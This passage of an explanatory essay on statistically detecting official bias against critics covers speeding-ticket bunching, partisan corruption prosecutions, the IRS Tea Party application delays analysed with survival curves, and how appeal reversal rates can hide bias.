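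Researchers can't observe how fast ticketed drivers were really going. But drivers' speeds should vary fairly smoothly, so an unusually large number of tickets at exactly 9 mph over the limit is a sign that officers reduced the recorded speed on some of them. Economists call this bunching, and they can compare its size between groups. Gigafact (2021) reported that officers wrote 34% of white drivers' tickets for exactly 9 mph over, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Some of those drivers really were going 9 mph over, so the percentages aren't discount rates, but the difference suggests that white drivers got more discounts.

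Suppose a Florida officer stops two drivers who were both going 15 mph over the limit, but records the white driver at 9 over and the Black driver at 15. Controlling for recorded speed would match the white driver with minority drivers recorded at 9 over, who pay the same fine, so the comparison would miss the favour. Inspectors who overstate the gravity of critics' violations hide bias in the same way, except that they misreport the critic's violation, while the Florida officer misreports the white driver's. If officials routinely go easier on other people, a critic may likewise be worse off despite receiving exactly the penalty the law prescribes, and the critic's file would show no error.

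Goncalves and Mello also estimated discrimination for each officer and found that 42% of officers discriminated, too many to blame on a few individuals. They calculated that moving officers between locations according to their leniency could reduce the overall disparity. A regulator with a few hostile officials could also try reassigning them, unless its leaders had given the instruction to withhold discounts.

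### Gordon's test: shorter sentences for opponents

Bias can also produce a smaller average penalty for the disfavoured group, as in the critics-and-fines example, where the agency pursued critics over trivial violations. In *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions*, the political scientist Gordon (2009) turned this kind of pattern into a test for bias. He compared members of the president's party with members of the opposition and did not study people who had criticised prosecutors.

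The removal of US Attorneys under President George W. Bush caused a scandal. Some of them had investigated Republicans for corruption or declined to bring cases against Democrats, and an internal Justice Department inquiry concluded that partisan considerations had been important in several of the removals. Against this background, Gordon asked whether prosecutors had used corruption law to persecute enemies or shield allies.

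In his model, officials decide whether to be corrupt and a prosecutor decides whether to pursue them. A biased prosecutor will file weaker cases against opponents than against allies. Good Authority, a political science site, summarised the result as the prosecutor casting a wide net for opponents but prosecuting only the most obviously corrupt allies. Cases against opponents should therefore tend to end in shorter sentences than cases against allies.

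Suppose the cases that reach a prosecutor warrant sentences spread evenly from 0 to 40 months. The prosecutor charges opponents in any case that warrants at least 10 months, so their sentences average 25 months. Allies are charged only if the case warrants at least 20 months, so their sentences average 30. The allies who go to prison serve longer on average only because the prosecutor didn't charge the less corrupt ones.

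As with the outcome test, the average can mislead if the two groups behave differently. Democrats might run more big-city governments, for example, and be involved in larger bribes. Gordon's solution was to compare two administrations, because Republicans were the president's allies under Bush and opponents under Clinton. A slide summary of his article gives these mean prison terms, in months:

| | Republicans | Democrats | President's party minus opposition |
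|---|---|---|---|
| Under Bush | 28.4 | 20.1 | 8.3 |
| Under Clinton | 12.4 | 18.9 | 6.5 |

The president's party received longer sentences under both presidents, as the model predicts. The combined difference is 14.9 months according to the same summary (14.8 from the rounded means), with a one-tailed p-value of .06. If there were no bias, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the predicted direction about 6% of the time. A two-tailed test, which also counts equally large differences in the other direction, would give a p-value of about .12, so the evidence is only suggestive.

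These means can't show which administration was biased. Let $d$ be the number of months by which Republicans' sentences would exceed Democrats' under an unbiased prosecutor, and let $b$ be the extra gap that each administration's bias creates:

$$d + b_{\text{Bush}} = 8.3 \qquad d - b_{\text{Clinton}} = -6.5$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $d$ and leaves only the sum of the two biases, about 15 months. If $d$ is zero, both administrations were biased by similar amounts. The bias was entirely under Clinton if Republicans' crimes would normally have brought sentences 8.3 months longer than Democrats' crimes, and entirely under Bush if Democrats' crimes would have brought sentences 6.5 months longer. The calculation assumes that $d$ was the same under both presidents, although the kinds of corruption that investigators uncovered may have changed.

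Gordon concluded that there was evidence of bias under both presidents. He also had evidence suggesting that the main results understated the bias under Bush and overstated it under Clinton, which would make $d$ negative in these equations. Good Authority considered that judgement difficult to make. It also noted that Democrats were targeted more often under both presidents, but little can be inferred about bias from that count without knowing how many Democrats and Republicans were corrupt.

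### Harsher deals for the president's own party

In *Tipping the Scales?*, Nyhan and Rehavi (2017) revisited the question with more detailed records and reached a different conclusion. They examined federal cases of state and local corruption from February 1993 to December 2008. Using news reports and public documents, they identified 489 defendants with public ties to a main party, 352 Democrats and 137 Republicans. About two-thirds counted only as associates, such as subordinates or relatives, of a known partisan. The data included 99% of the partisans Gordon had identified, so the disagreement is mainly about interpretation.

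They found the same kind of gap as Gordon. Before 2005, opposition defendants received sentences about 9 months shorter than members of the president's party. But the most serious initial charge carried an average maximum sentence of 164 months for the opposition and 159 for the president's party. If prosecutors had charged opponents over lesser crimes, the opposition's charges should have been milder.

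Nyhan and Rehavi found that the difference arose after charging. Before 2005, prosecutors were about 15 percentage points more likely to recommend a reduced sentence for an opposition defendant. Defendants from the president's party were about 18 points more likely to be convicted without a plea agreement, as one would expect if prosecutors offered them worse terms. Nyhan and Rehavi suggest that prosecutors feared appearing lenient toward their own party. A generous deal for a political ally can ruin a prosecutor's reputation, and party leaders have little reason to defend an ally after a conviction.

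To test this explanation, they used the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker*, which made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Until then, judges had to follow the guidelines, which gave prosecutors' recommendations and plea terms great influence. If members of the president's party had committed worse crimes, judges should have continued to give them longer sentences after *Booker*. If the gap came from prosecutors' reluctance to offer them ordinary deals, judges could now correct it.

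After *Booker*, the estimated sentencing gap fell from 9.35 months to about half a month. The difference in plea agreements also largely disappeared, and the difference in recommendations reversed, with prosecutors about 12 percentage points less likely to recommend a reduction for the opposition. *Booker* could not have influenced the choice of cases charged before the decision but sentenced afterwards. The sentencing gap disappeared in those cases too, although the smaller sample gave less precise estimates.

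This is good evidence against the idea that prosecutors pursued opponents over milder crimes, but it is less informative about whether they pursued them on weaker evidence. A prosecutor who might lose at trial has reason to offer a better deal. Weak evidence against opponents could therefore have produced the lenient recommendations, the additional pleas and the shorter sentences before *Booker*. After *Booker* gave judges more freedom, the prosecutor's offer mattered less, and sentences may have moved closer to what the crime deserved. The gap would then have disappeared even if Gordon was right about the evidence.

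Equal charges don't settle this either, because the maximum sentence for a crime doesn't measure the strength of the evidence and is only a rough measure of severity. The same maximum can apply to a small fraud and an enormous one. The period after *Booker* also fell almost entirely under Bush, so a change in the kinds of Republican and Democratic cases could be mistaken for an effect of the decision.

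Nyhan and Rehavi also reported averages for the 2,055 other defendants, most of whom had no known connection to a party:

| | President's party | Opposition | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 200 | 289 | 2,055 |
| Guilty of at least one charge | 89.5% | 82.0% | 79.6% |
| Mean prison term (months) | 20.3 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Mean weeks from receiving the case to filing charges | 66 | 45 | 44 |

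Nyhan and Rehavi describe the two parties' conviction rates as relatively comparable, but the opposition's rate was lower, as one would expect if prosecutors had charged its members on weaker evidence. If all defendants' outcomes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But many were co-defendants in the same case, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

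The last column matters more for research on critics. Courts convicted opposition defendants about as often as the other defendants, and prosecutors took about as long to charge them. Defendants from the president's party differ on both measures. This looks more like special treatment of allies than persecution of opponents, although the third group includes 613 people whom Nyhan and Rehavi couldn't identify and who may have committed different kinds of crime. A study that compared a regulator's critics only with its friends could mistake favours to friends for punishment of critics, so the comparison group should include employers who have taken no side.

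### Charges before an election

Prosecutors who avoid bias where others can easily see it may still be biased in when they file charges. Corruption cases stay confidential until then, so outsiders can't tell whether a case was ready months earlier. Nyhan and Rehavi found large partisan differences in timing. Among defendants charged within 24 weeks of an election, prosecutors filed 70% of opposition cases before the vote, compared with 55% of cases against the president's party. Over the whole period, the median time from receiving a case to filing charges was 15 weeks for the opposition and 45 weeks for the president's party.

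The difference in waiting time could mean that prosecutors delayed cases to protect allies, or that they wanted more evidence before charging one. The second explanation would support Gordon's account. Election Day helps separate politics from ordinary preparation, because the evidence in a case doesn't suddenly change when the polls close. Nyhan and Rehavi estimated that the opposition's share of partisan defendants fell by about 50 percentage points at that moment. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8 to 92 points, so we can be more confident that the share fell than about how much it fell.

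Nyhan and Rehavi also found that prosecutors charged opposition defendants faster before elections than after. Charges did not drop significantly after early November for defendants without known party ties, or for opposition defendants in years without an election. To check whether investigators had sent more cases against the opposition as the vote approached, they removed cases that prosecutors received within 12 weeks of an election. The estimates remained similar, though some became less precise.

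Prosecutors may have had a career incentive to behave this way. Of 94 assistant US attorneys whose pre-election charges fell relatively more on the opposition, 10 later became US Attorneys, compared with 2 of 64 whose charges fell relatively more on the president's party. US Attorneys whose pre-election charges fell relatively more on the opposition were also more likely to become federal judges. Neither difference was quite significant at the 5% level, and ambitious prosecutors may differ in other ways, so this can't show that the timing of charges earned them promotion.

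Nyhan and Rehavi found no measurable difference in conviction rates between cases filed before and after elections, though their estimates were imprecise. If prosecutors changed only the timing, opponents faced charges they would have faced anyway, but when the news could most hurt their party. A regulator could treat a critic similarly by announcing a fine of the usual size the week before a vote on its budget.

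### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Good data on cases that prosecutors decided not to bring would help most, as Good Authority pointed out when discussing an early version of Gordon's paper. If the Justice Department released every corruption case that investigators had referred to it, including those that prosecutors declined, former prosecutors could read the files with names and parties removed. They could then rate the seriousness of the conduct separately from the strength of the evidence.

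If Gordon is right, prosecutors will have charged opponents more often than allies in cases with the same ratings. For example, when the conduct was serious and the evidence middling, they might have charged 60% of opponents but only 30% of allies. If Nyhan and Rehavi are right, the charging rates will match, and the difference will appear in the plea offers. Researchers would need the offers that defendants refused as well as those they accepted, because an ally who went to trial may have refused a bad offer. Both explanations could also be correct, with prosecutors demanding stronger evidence before charging an ally and then refusing to bargain.

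State courts might supply some of the missing cases. Nyhan and Rehavi (2018), in a later version of *Tipping the Scales?*, note that most of these corruption offences are also state crimes, so when federal prosecutors refuse a case, investigators can take it to state prosecutors. If federal prosecutors required stronger evidence to charge allies than opponents, state prosecutors should be able to win more of the refused cases against allies than of those against opponents. State prosecutors have party loyalties too, so their results would be weaker evidence than the files themselves.

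Davis and White found that corruption convictions fell when a governor shared the president's party. This fits Gordon's account somewhat better, since harsher plea deals alone wouldn't reduce the number of convictions. But we can't tell from their statewide count whether the missing convictions would have been of allies.

A study of critics would need similar records from the regulator, including draft citations, any changes to the type or number of violations before the agency issued the final citation, and every settlement offer. It would also need the cases in which an inspector recommended a penalty but a supervisor closed the case without one. An agency that keeps only the final citation and the amount paid has discarded most of the evidence about how it chose the penalty.

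## Processing time: delay and haste as unequal treatment

An authority can reach the same decisions about critics as about everyone else and still hurt them by deciding too late or too early. Delay does the most damage when someone needs the authority's permission or money. A restaurant owner without a permit pays rent on an empty building, an association without a registration may be unable to open a bank account, and a firm waiting for a tax refund may have to borrow. While charges are unresolved, they can scare off customers and lenders, even if the authority eventually drops them.

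Haste can harm someone who expects a fine, and they may welcome delay. Prosecutors can hurt a politician by filing charges just before an election, as some US prosecutors apparently did to opposition politicians. A regulator can give a critic two weeks to produce five years of records, then count a late answer as a refusal. Researchers should therefore time each step separately and decide in advance whether delay or haste is worse for the person at that step. If critics get 10 days to reply and then wait 150 days for a decision, while others get 60 days and wait 100, both groups' cases take 160 days, but the critics are worse off at both steps.

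### Why averages over closed cases mislead

Agencies often report the average processing time for closed cases. Suppose 100 critics and 100 others apply for a licence on the same day. A year later, the agency has closed 40 of the critics' cases and 90 of the others', after an average of 90 days in each group. The averages are identical, but 60 critics are still waiting, compared with 10 of the others.

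Adding the open cases at their current age gives averages of 118 days for the comparison group and 255 for critics. Both figures are too low, because the open cases will get older. The closed-case average can also rise when the agency clears its backlog, making the agency look worse. If the agency decided the critics' 60 remaining cases on day 400, their closed-case average would rise from 90 days to 276.

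### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Researchers call a case censored if it is still open when they collect the data, because its full duration is unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with survival analysis. A survival curve shows the share of cases still open after each length of time. In the licence example, the curves are at 10% and 60% after a year.

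Applications usually arrive on different dates, so some have had less time to close. Suppose an agency decides 20 of 100 critics' applications within 100 days of filing. Of the 80 still open at that age, 20 arrived exactly 100 days before the researcher collected the data, so nobody knows how they will continue. The agency decides 15 of the other 60 in the next 100 days. The estimated share still open after 200 days is

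$$\frac{80}{100} \times \frac{45}{60} = 60\%$$

The calculation includes the 20 recent applications for the first 100 days and then drops them. Excluding them from the start would have given 56%, and assuming they all stayed open would have given 65%.

The hazard is the chance that a case closes in the next day or month, given that it is still open. If an agency closes 20% of the comparison group's open cases each month and 10% of the critics', the hazard ratio is 0.5. After a year, about 7% of the comparison cases and 28% of the critics' cases would still be open. A regression model can estimate this ratio among applications of the same type and complexity. The model shouldn't control for the number of information requests, because an agency can delay a case by sending more of them.

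A single hazard ratio also assumes that critics' disadvantage stays the same as cases get older. If an agency ignored critics' files for a year and then rushed through them, the slow and fast periods would partly cancel out in that ratio. It is safer to look at the curves first, then estimate separate ratios for the first year and the time after it.

### Withdrawal as a separate ending

Survival analysis assumes that a censored case would have closed at the same rate as similar cases that stayed under observation. This is reasonable when a case is censored because the data end on a certain date, but not when the applicant withdrew, since they may have given up because of the delay.

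Suppose that after a year an agency has approved 70 of 100 comparison applications and 40 of 100 critics' applications. Thirty applications in each group are still open, and the other 30 critics withdrew in the first week. If the researcher counts withdrawals as closed cases, the curves showing the share of applications still open both end at 30%, and the agency appears fair. If the researcher counts them as censored cases, the estimated approval rate for critics is based on the 70 who stayed and comes to 57%, although only 40% of the critics who applied got a licence.

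Tracking each outcome separately prevents an agency from improving its record by wearing applicants out until they withdraw. At each point after filing, this method shows what share of the original applicants the agency has approved or denied, what share have withdrawn, and what share are still waiting.

### Tea Party applications at the IRS

Open cases and withdrawals both matter in the best-known American example. From 2010, the IRS held up nearly 300 applications for tax exemption from groups it suspected of campaign activity. Many came from the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed high taxes and government spending. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, audited how the agency had handled the applications (TIGTA, 2013).

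The IRS had a legitimate reason to ask about politics. Charities may not take part in election campaigns, while social-welfare organisations may do so only if campaigning isn't their primary activity. The regulations didn't specify how to measure "primary", so staff had to judge each organisation on its facts.

In early 2010, staff at the Cincinnati office that reviews applications began searching for groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names. By June 2011 they were also selecting applications that dealt with government spending, debt or taxes, or that criticised how the country was being run. This last criterion selected groups because they were critics, though of the government in general and not of the IRS. TIGTA couldn't determine which applications staff had picked because of policy positions. Lois Lerner, who headed the IRS division for tax-exempt organisations, ordered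 neutral criteria in July 2011. In January 2012 staff went back to selecting by policy position without senior approval, and officials in Washington changed the criteria again in May.

TIGTA also sampled social-welfare applications that staff had not sent to the special team. It found 16 with signs of significant campaign activity and estimated, with a wide margin of error, that staff had overlooked about 185 such applications. None of the 16 had any of the three names. TIGTA concluded that staff had sent every application with such a name to the team. This is better evidence of unequal selection than the search terms alone, because it concerns groups with the same signs of campaign activity.

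The outcome test would have been misleading here. About a third of the applications sent to the team had one of the three names, and TIGTA found signs of significant campaign activity in roughly 83% of those, compared with 62% of the rest. Under the test, the higher rate would suggest that staff were lenient towards groups they had in fact picked by name.

The investigation was also excessive. The team sent 170 organisations letters asking for more information, and 98 of them received questions that the IRS later judged unnecessary. There were seven kinds of question:

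- the names of donors
- the issues that mattered to the organisation, and its position on them
- who attended its events and what they talked about
- whether its officers had run or would run for public office
- the political affiliations of its officers and speakers
- people's jobs outside the organisation
- the activities of other organisations

The IRS told TIGTA that it had decided to destroy the donor lists it shouldn't have requested.

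### Thirteen months without work

The team stopped work on the applications in October 2010 and did not resume until November 2011. It was waiting for advice from technical staff in Washington, who were trying to decide two Tea Party applications as test cases. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *The Internal Revenue Service's Processing of 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) Applications* (2015), one employee took eight months to write up findings on the two cases, and several rounds of review followed. By August 2011 the IRS was not much closer to deciding them than in April 2010. Staff in Washington also started writing a guide for the Cincinnati staff, but an acting director called the draft "too lawyerly" and nobody finished it.

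TIGTA attributed the halt partly to miscommunication, and reported that the Cincinnati programme manager thought work was continuing. But the Senate Finance Committee quotes an October 2010 email in which Cindy Thomas, a Cincinnati manager, told Washington that her staff were just "sitting" on the applications. This weakens the miscommunication explanation. It also suggests that Thomas did not want the delay, because she was asking for a way to get the cases moving.

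In early 2012, the IRS sent letters giving applicants two or three weeks to answer, some of whom had heard nothing from the agency for more than a year. That response time was standard in the agency's manual, so a comparison of deadlines would have shown equal treatment. After complaints reached the press, the IRS gave applicants another 60 days.

George (2013), in *A Review of Criteria Used by the IRS to Identify 501(c)(4) Applications*, the inspector general's Senate testimony of 21 May 2013, gave the results for 296 applications as of 17 December 2012:

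| Status | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 108 | 36% |
| Withdrawn | 28 | 9% |
| Denied | 0 | 0% |
| Open for 206 to 1,138 days | 160 | 54% |

Comparing denial rates would not have revealed bias, because the IRS had approved every application it had decided. More than half of the groups were still waiting for a decision, and some had waited through both the 2010 and 2012 elections. Counting the 28 withdrawn applications as completed cases would raise the apparent completion rate from 36% to 46%.

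The IRS can also end an application without formally denying it. It closes a case as "Failure to Establish" if the applicant doesn't answer a request for information, according to TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017). An agency could use intrusive questions and a short deadline to end critics' applications this way, so these closures need their own category too.

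Waiting could cost applicants money. Donors may hesitate to give to a charity without approved status, and groups can miss out on state tax exemptions and cheaper postage. A social-welfare organisation doesn't have to apply and can operate while it waits, but if the IRS refuses its application, the organisation may owe more than two years of back taxes. Charities can sue if the IRS takes longer than 270 days. By May 2012, 32 of the charities in the queue had waited that long and had answered every request on time, but TIGTA found that none had sued. A lack of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that applicants are content.

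### Measuring the delay

TIGTA reported that the open cases had been waiting an average of 574 days, while the average for other applications that needed more information was 238 days. These figures aren't directly comparable. The first leaves out the 136 applications that had already ended and counts only the wait so far for the rest. The second covers only applications that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2012, so it omits ordinary applicants who were still waiting.

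Many non-political applications may also have been delayed. IRS managers later told TIGTA that all applications needing more information had been delayed in those years. Fram (2015), in *IRS commissioner says backlog of 60,000 applications for tax-exempt status is gone*, reported that the agency had to clear a large general backlog. The political cases probably did take longer, since their team had stopped work for 13 months, but we can't determine how much longer from the two averages.

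The ages of the open cases give a more reliable figure. Of the 160 open cases, 129 had been open for more than a year, so at least 44% of the 296 groups waited that long without a decision. The true share is probably higher, because some of the approved groups must also have waited more than a year. A researcher would need the filing and closing dates of every application, including those that never went to the team, to draw full survival curves. The best comparison group would be the estimated 185 organisations with similar signs of campaign activity that staff had overlooked. About 44 of these were approved with few or no questions.

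Some of the 160 open cases stayed open for years longer. TIGTA's *Status of Actions Taken to Improve the Processing of Tax-Exempt Applications* (2015) found that the IRS had finished 149 of the 160. The Albuquerque Tea Party, one of the original test cases, was still waiting in April 2015, according to The Washington Times (2015).

### Mismanagement or political bias

TIGTA blamed ineffective management. IRS officials told its auditors that nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria, and Cincinnati staff said that "Tea Party" was shorthand for any application that might involve campaigning. The IRS replied to the audit that the staff had wanted to work efficiently and had handled the cases they selected by name in the same way as the others.

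The available figures give some support to the claim of equal handling. After training in May 2012, the IRS approved another 102 applications. Groups with one of the three names filed 29 of these, or 28%, slightly below their share of the queue. But equal delay within the queue doesn't make the delay fair if staff put some groups there because of their names. Most of the unequal treatment could have come from selection, with the halt then making selection far more harmful.

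The Senate Finance Committee's joint investigation also found that managers had failed to control the process, but Democrats and Republicans disagreed about why. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reported that Democrats called the affair gross mismanagement and denied political targeting, while Republicans complained that they could not find out how far the Treasury and the White House were involved. Republicans also accused Lerner of pursuing a liberal agenda, which she denied.

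Both parties agreed that left-leaning groups had suffered too. The Senate Finance Committee found that the IRS had flagged names such as "Progressive", "Occupy" and "Emerge" in its lists and training materials, along with successors to ACORN, a disbanded network of community organisations. Some of these applicants faced long delays and inappropriate questions. The change to neutral wording in July 2011 also added groups of every political leaning to the queue. This may have narrowed the gap between conservative and other groups, but only by making more of the others wait.

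TIGTA's 2017 follow-up looked at 17 other selection criteria, and reported how long the IRS took over the political cases connected with each. These are the results for the four left-leaning labels:

| Label | Cases | Under 1 year | 1 to 2 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 61 | 53 | 7 | 1 |
| ACORN successors | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Emerge | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Occupy | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

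The choice of label greatly affects the result. Only 13% of the "Progressive" cases took more than a year, compared with 72% of the other three groups combined. A writer could cite the first figure to show that the left was treated well, or the second to show that both sides suffered equally.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the Tea Party queue. The IRS had kept a list of selected cases for only one of the 17 criteria, which concerned healthcare legislation. For the others, TIGTA had to search for likely names and case records. It found 146 political cases, but could confirm for only 83 of them that the IRS had used the criteria in processing. Many of the "Progressive" cases may never have received special attention. The ACORN label also had a different origin, since members of Congress had alleged that the original organisation was breaking tax law. TIGTA's *Agency Statement On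 Audit Report* (2017) warned that the criteria were hard to compare, but noted that they had affected far fewer organisations than the criteria in the 2013 audit.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that the IRS delayed only conservatives. It doesn't rule out bias against them, because an agency can mistreat a few groups on one side and many on the other. Researchers could test the mismanagement explanation by comparing the political queue with non-political applications that also had to wait for advice from Washington. If those waited just as long, incompetence would be enough to explain the halt, but not the choice of names.

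### Three-quarters of the queue

In July 2012 the IRS counted the groups in the queue by political leaning, and TIGTA published the results in its 2017 follow-up. Judging by names alone, the IRS classed about three-quarters of 199 social-welfare applicants as conservative and fewer than 10 as liberal or progressive. Among 84 charities, slightly over half seemed conservative and the rest had no obvious leaning.

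The three-quarters figure, often read as a measure of bias, is a share of the selected cases rather than a selection rate. As with the draft resisters in *Wayte*, the denominator is missing, which here is the number of conservative and liberal groups with political aims that applied. Suppose the queue held 150 conservative and 9 liberal social-welfare groups. If 300 conservative and 18 liberal groups with political aims had applied, the IRS would have selected half of each. If 200 and 180 had applied, it would have selected 75% of the conservative groups and 5% of the liberal ones.

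The first possibility is plausible because the Tea Party was a new movement whose local groups were applying at about the same time. Applications for social-welfare status rose from 1,735 in fiscal year 2010 to 3,357 in 2012, although some of the increase may have come from older organisations reapplying. Nobody has shown how many of the applicants were conservative. The pool should also include only groups whose applications showed signs of campaign activity, since the IRS had good reason to examine those.

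TIGTA's samples of overlooked applications could have helped supply the denominator, but its 2013 audit did not assess any group's political leaning. It established only that none of the 16 overlooked groups had one of the three names, and a conservative group can easily have another name. Reviewers who didn't know which applications the IRS had selected could classify the sampled groups by their stated aims. The reviewers would need a larger sample from the roughly 4,500 applications that staff never sent to the team, because 16 cases are too few for a precise selection rate.

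## Appeals: what reversal rates show and conceal

An appeal can correct a biased decision, but only for people who use it. None of the charities that could have sued the IRS over its delays did so. The officials or judges who hear appeals may also be biased, so researchers have to test appeals for bias as well as treat them as a check on the earlier stages.

Bias can enter an appeal at several points. Charging 4,000 to hear a challenge to a 3,000 fine will discourage almost everyone, but officials who can waive the fee can waive it for friends. They can accept a late filing from one employer and reject one from another. Whoever assigns cases can send critics to the panel that rarely reverses a decision. After a critic wins, the agency can refund the fine within a month, appeal to a higher court, or impose the same penalty again on a new ground.

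Deference to the agency can hurt critics even when reviewers apply it evenly. Many reviewers will uphold a penalty they would have set lower, as long as it was reasonable. Suppose any fine from 1,000 to 5,000 is reasonable for a certain violation, and an agency fines critics 5,000 and everyone else 1,000. A reviewer who takes the cases one at a time will uphold every fine and miss the bias, which appears only when someone compares the two groups.

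### Errors made and errors corrected

Take 100 penalties on critics, of which 40 are wrong, and 100 penalties on other people, of which 10 are wrong. If everyone appeals and the reviewers are accurate, they will reverse 40% of the critics' penalties and 10% of the others', which exposes the bias in the earlier stages. But suppose the reviewers are biased too, and correct only a quarter of the errors against critics:

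| | Critics | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong penalties | 40 | 10 |
| Reversed by accurate reviewers | 40 | 10 |
| Reversed by biased reviewers | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong penalties that survive biased review | 30 | 0 |

Both reversal rates are now 10%, and two biased stages look neutral. If everyone appeals and reviewers never overturn a correct penalty, the rate is a product of two numbers:

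$$\text{reversal rate} = \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors corrected}$$

How often the original decisions were wrong, and how often reviewers corrected the errors, can't be worked out from the reversal rate alone. If 40% of appealed decisions were wrong in one group and 10% in the other, and reviewers corrected only a quarter of the errors in each, the reversal rates would be 10% and 2.5%, and the ratio between the groups would still be four to one. Weak review is therefore less of a problem for researchers than review that is uneven between groups. Uneven review is a particular risk when the reviewers share the original officials' loyalties or when the same AI model decides both the case and the appeal.

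Reversal rates can also make an unbiased agency look biased. If the agency made 10 errors in each group, but reviewers who feared bad publicity also overturned 30 correct penalties on critics, the reversal rates would again be 40% and 10%, even though only the reviewers were biased.

Outside experts can help separate the two stages by rereading the penalties that reviewers upheld, without knowing which ones involved critics. In the example with biased reviewers, the experts would find that 30 of the 90 upheld penalties on critics were wrong, compared with none of the 90 in the other group.

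### Which penalties reach a reviewer

Many people accept a penalty or settle instead of appealing. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee (2025) set out the model behind this claim and review four decades of tests.

In the model, every case lies somewhere on a line, and the claimant should win if it lies beyond a certain point, the legal standard. Each side estimates the case's position with some error. They go to trial only if the claimant is more optimistic than the defendant by enough to justify the expense:

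$$P_c - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

Here $P_c$ and $P_d$ are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the claimant will win, $C$ is the total cost of a trial, $S$ is the total cost of settling, and $J$ is the amount at stake.

Disagreement matters most in close cases. If the claimant places the case at the legal standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, they put the claimant's chances at 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower, the gap is only about 2 points, and the two sides will probably settle. Trials therefore consist mainly of close cases. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the claimants' win rate approaches 50% as the two sides' predictions become more accurate, whatever the legal standard and however many of the original claims were good.

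Two groups can have the same reversal rate even when the agency wrongly penalises one of them far more often. Suppose an agency penalises 100 critics, 40 of them wrongly, and 100 other employers, 10 of them wrongly. It withdraws 30 of the wrong penalties on critics because they are obviously wrong, and 50 of the 60 correctly penalised critics see no point in appealing. That leaves ten wrong and ten correct penalties, and accurate reviewers reverse half. In the comparison group, the agency withdraws seven wrong penalties and 87 of the 90 correctly penalised employers don't appeal, which leaves three of each kind and again a reversal rate of 50%. A researcher can see the fourfold difference in errors by adding the withdrawn penalties to the reversed ones, which gives 40 for critics and 10 for the others. However, OSHA's totals leave out violations deleted in a settlement.

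Later work has undermined Priest and Klein's view that selection is so strong that win rates reveal nothing about the legal standard or the quality of the claims. They inferred from a trial rate of 1% that 99% of US cases settled, but judges decide many cases without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at about two-thirds, and often 20% or less in other countries. At such rates, selection distorts the win rate but leaves some information in it. Schweizer's *Litigated Cases* (2016) credits Klerman and Lee's 2014 work with showing that selection is only partial under plausible circumstances.

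Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test, which concerns US employment discrimination. Siegelman and Donohue expected workers to bring weaker claims in recessions, when a new job is harder to find. Win rates fell, whereas they would have stayed the same if they carried no information.

The cases that settle can also be either the stronger or the weaker ones. Experts who read the files of medical malpractice claims found that 10% of the claims involving a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of those without one, so the stronger claims were more likely to settle. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, the weaker cases were more likely to settle. For a time, judges asked juries for verdicts even in cases the parties had already settled, and the juries found 37% of those defendants guilty, compared with 82% in cases that had not settled. A researcher who knows only that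 some appeals settled can't assume that those were the strong ones.

A difference in win rates between critics and others is harder to interpret than a change over time or a difference between judges, because critics and others may settle differently. In many later models, the side with better information wins more often because it settles the cases it expects to lose. An agency that investigated critics intensively would know which of its penalties on them were weak. It could withdraw those and win most of the remaining appeals, so intensive investigation could itself lower the critics' reversal rate.

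### Fear, money and defiance

Critics may also have their own reasons for appealing or staying silent. Suppose the agency treats everyone alike, and 20 of every 100 penalties are wrong in both groups. In the comparison group, all 20 of the wrongly penalised employers appeal, as do 20 of the others. Accurate reviewers reverse half of these appeals. Critics' results depend on how they respond to a penalty:

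| Critics' response | Wrong penalties appealed | Correct penalties appealed | Reversal rate | Wrong penalties uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the comparison group | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| Fear retaliation, so appeal only when almost sure to win | 12 | 3 | 80% | 8 |
| Half can't afford a lawyer | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Appeal every penalty on principle | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0 |

The same error rate produces reversal rates from 20% to 80%. When critics are afraid to appeal, the agency looks biased at the penalty stage, but the actual harm is that eight critics accepted penalties they should have appealed. When critics can't afford to appeal, even more errors go uncorrected, yet the reversal rate doesn't change.

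Researchers should report what share of each group appealed alongside the reversal rates. They can also check whether fear of retaliation is reasonable by comparing how soon the agency reinspected employers after an appeal and after a similar penalty that nobody appealed. A shorter interval after appeals would not by itself prove retaliation, because employers already on bad terms with the agency may be more likely to appeal.

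### Reversed death sentences

Automatic appeals avoid the problem of who chooses to appeal. In the United States, a state high court reviews every death sentence, whether or not the defendant asks. Alesina and La Ferrara (2011), in *A Test of Racial Bias in Capital Sentencing*, used the outcomes of these reviews to test for racial bias at trial. They compared cases by the race of the defendant and victim and did not study critics of the government.

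For the years 1973 to 1995, they traced the race of defendant and victim in 3,717 first appeals to state courts and just over 500 final reviews by federal courts, which hear a case only after the state courts have upheld the death sentence. Higher courts reversed a little over a third of the sentences at each stage. In earlier research on the same appeals, 75% of defendants whose death sentences were reversed received a lesser sentence at retrial, 18% received another death sentence and 7% were found innocent.

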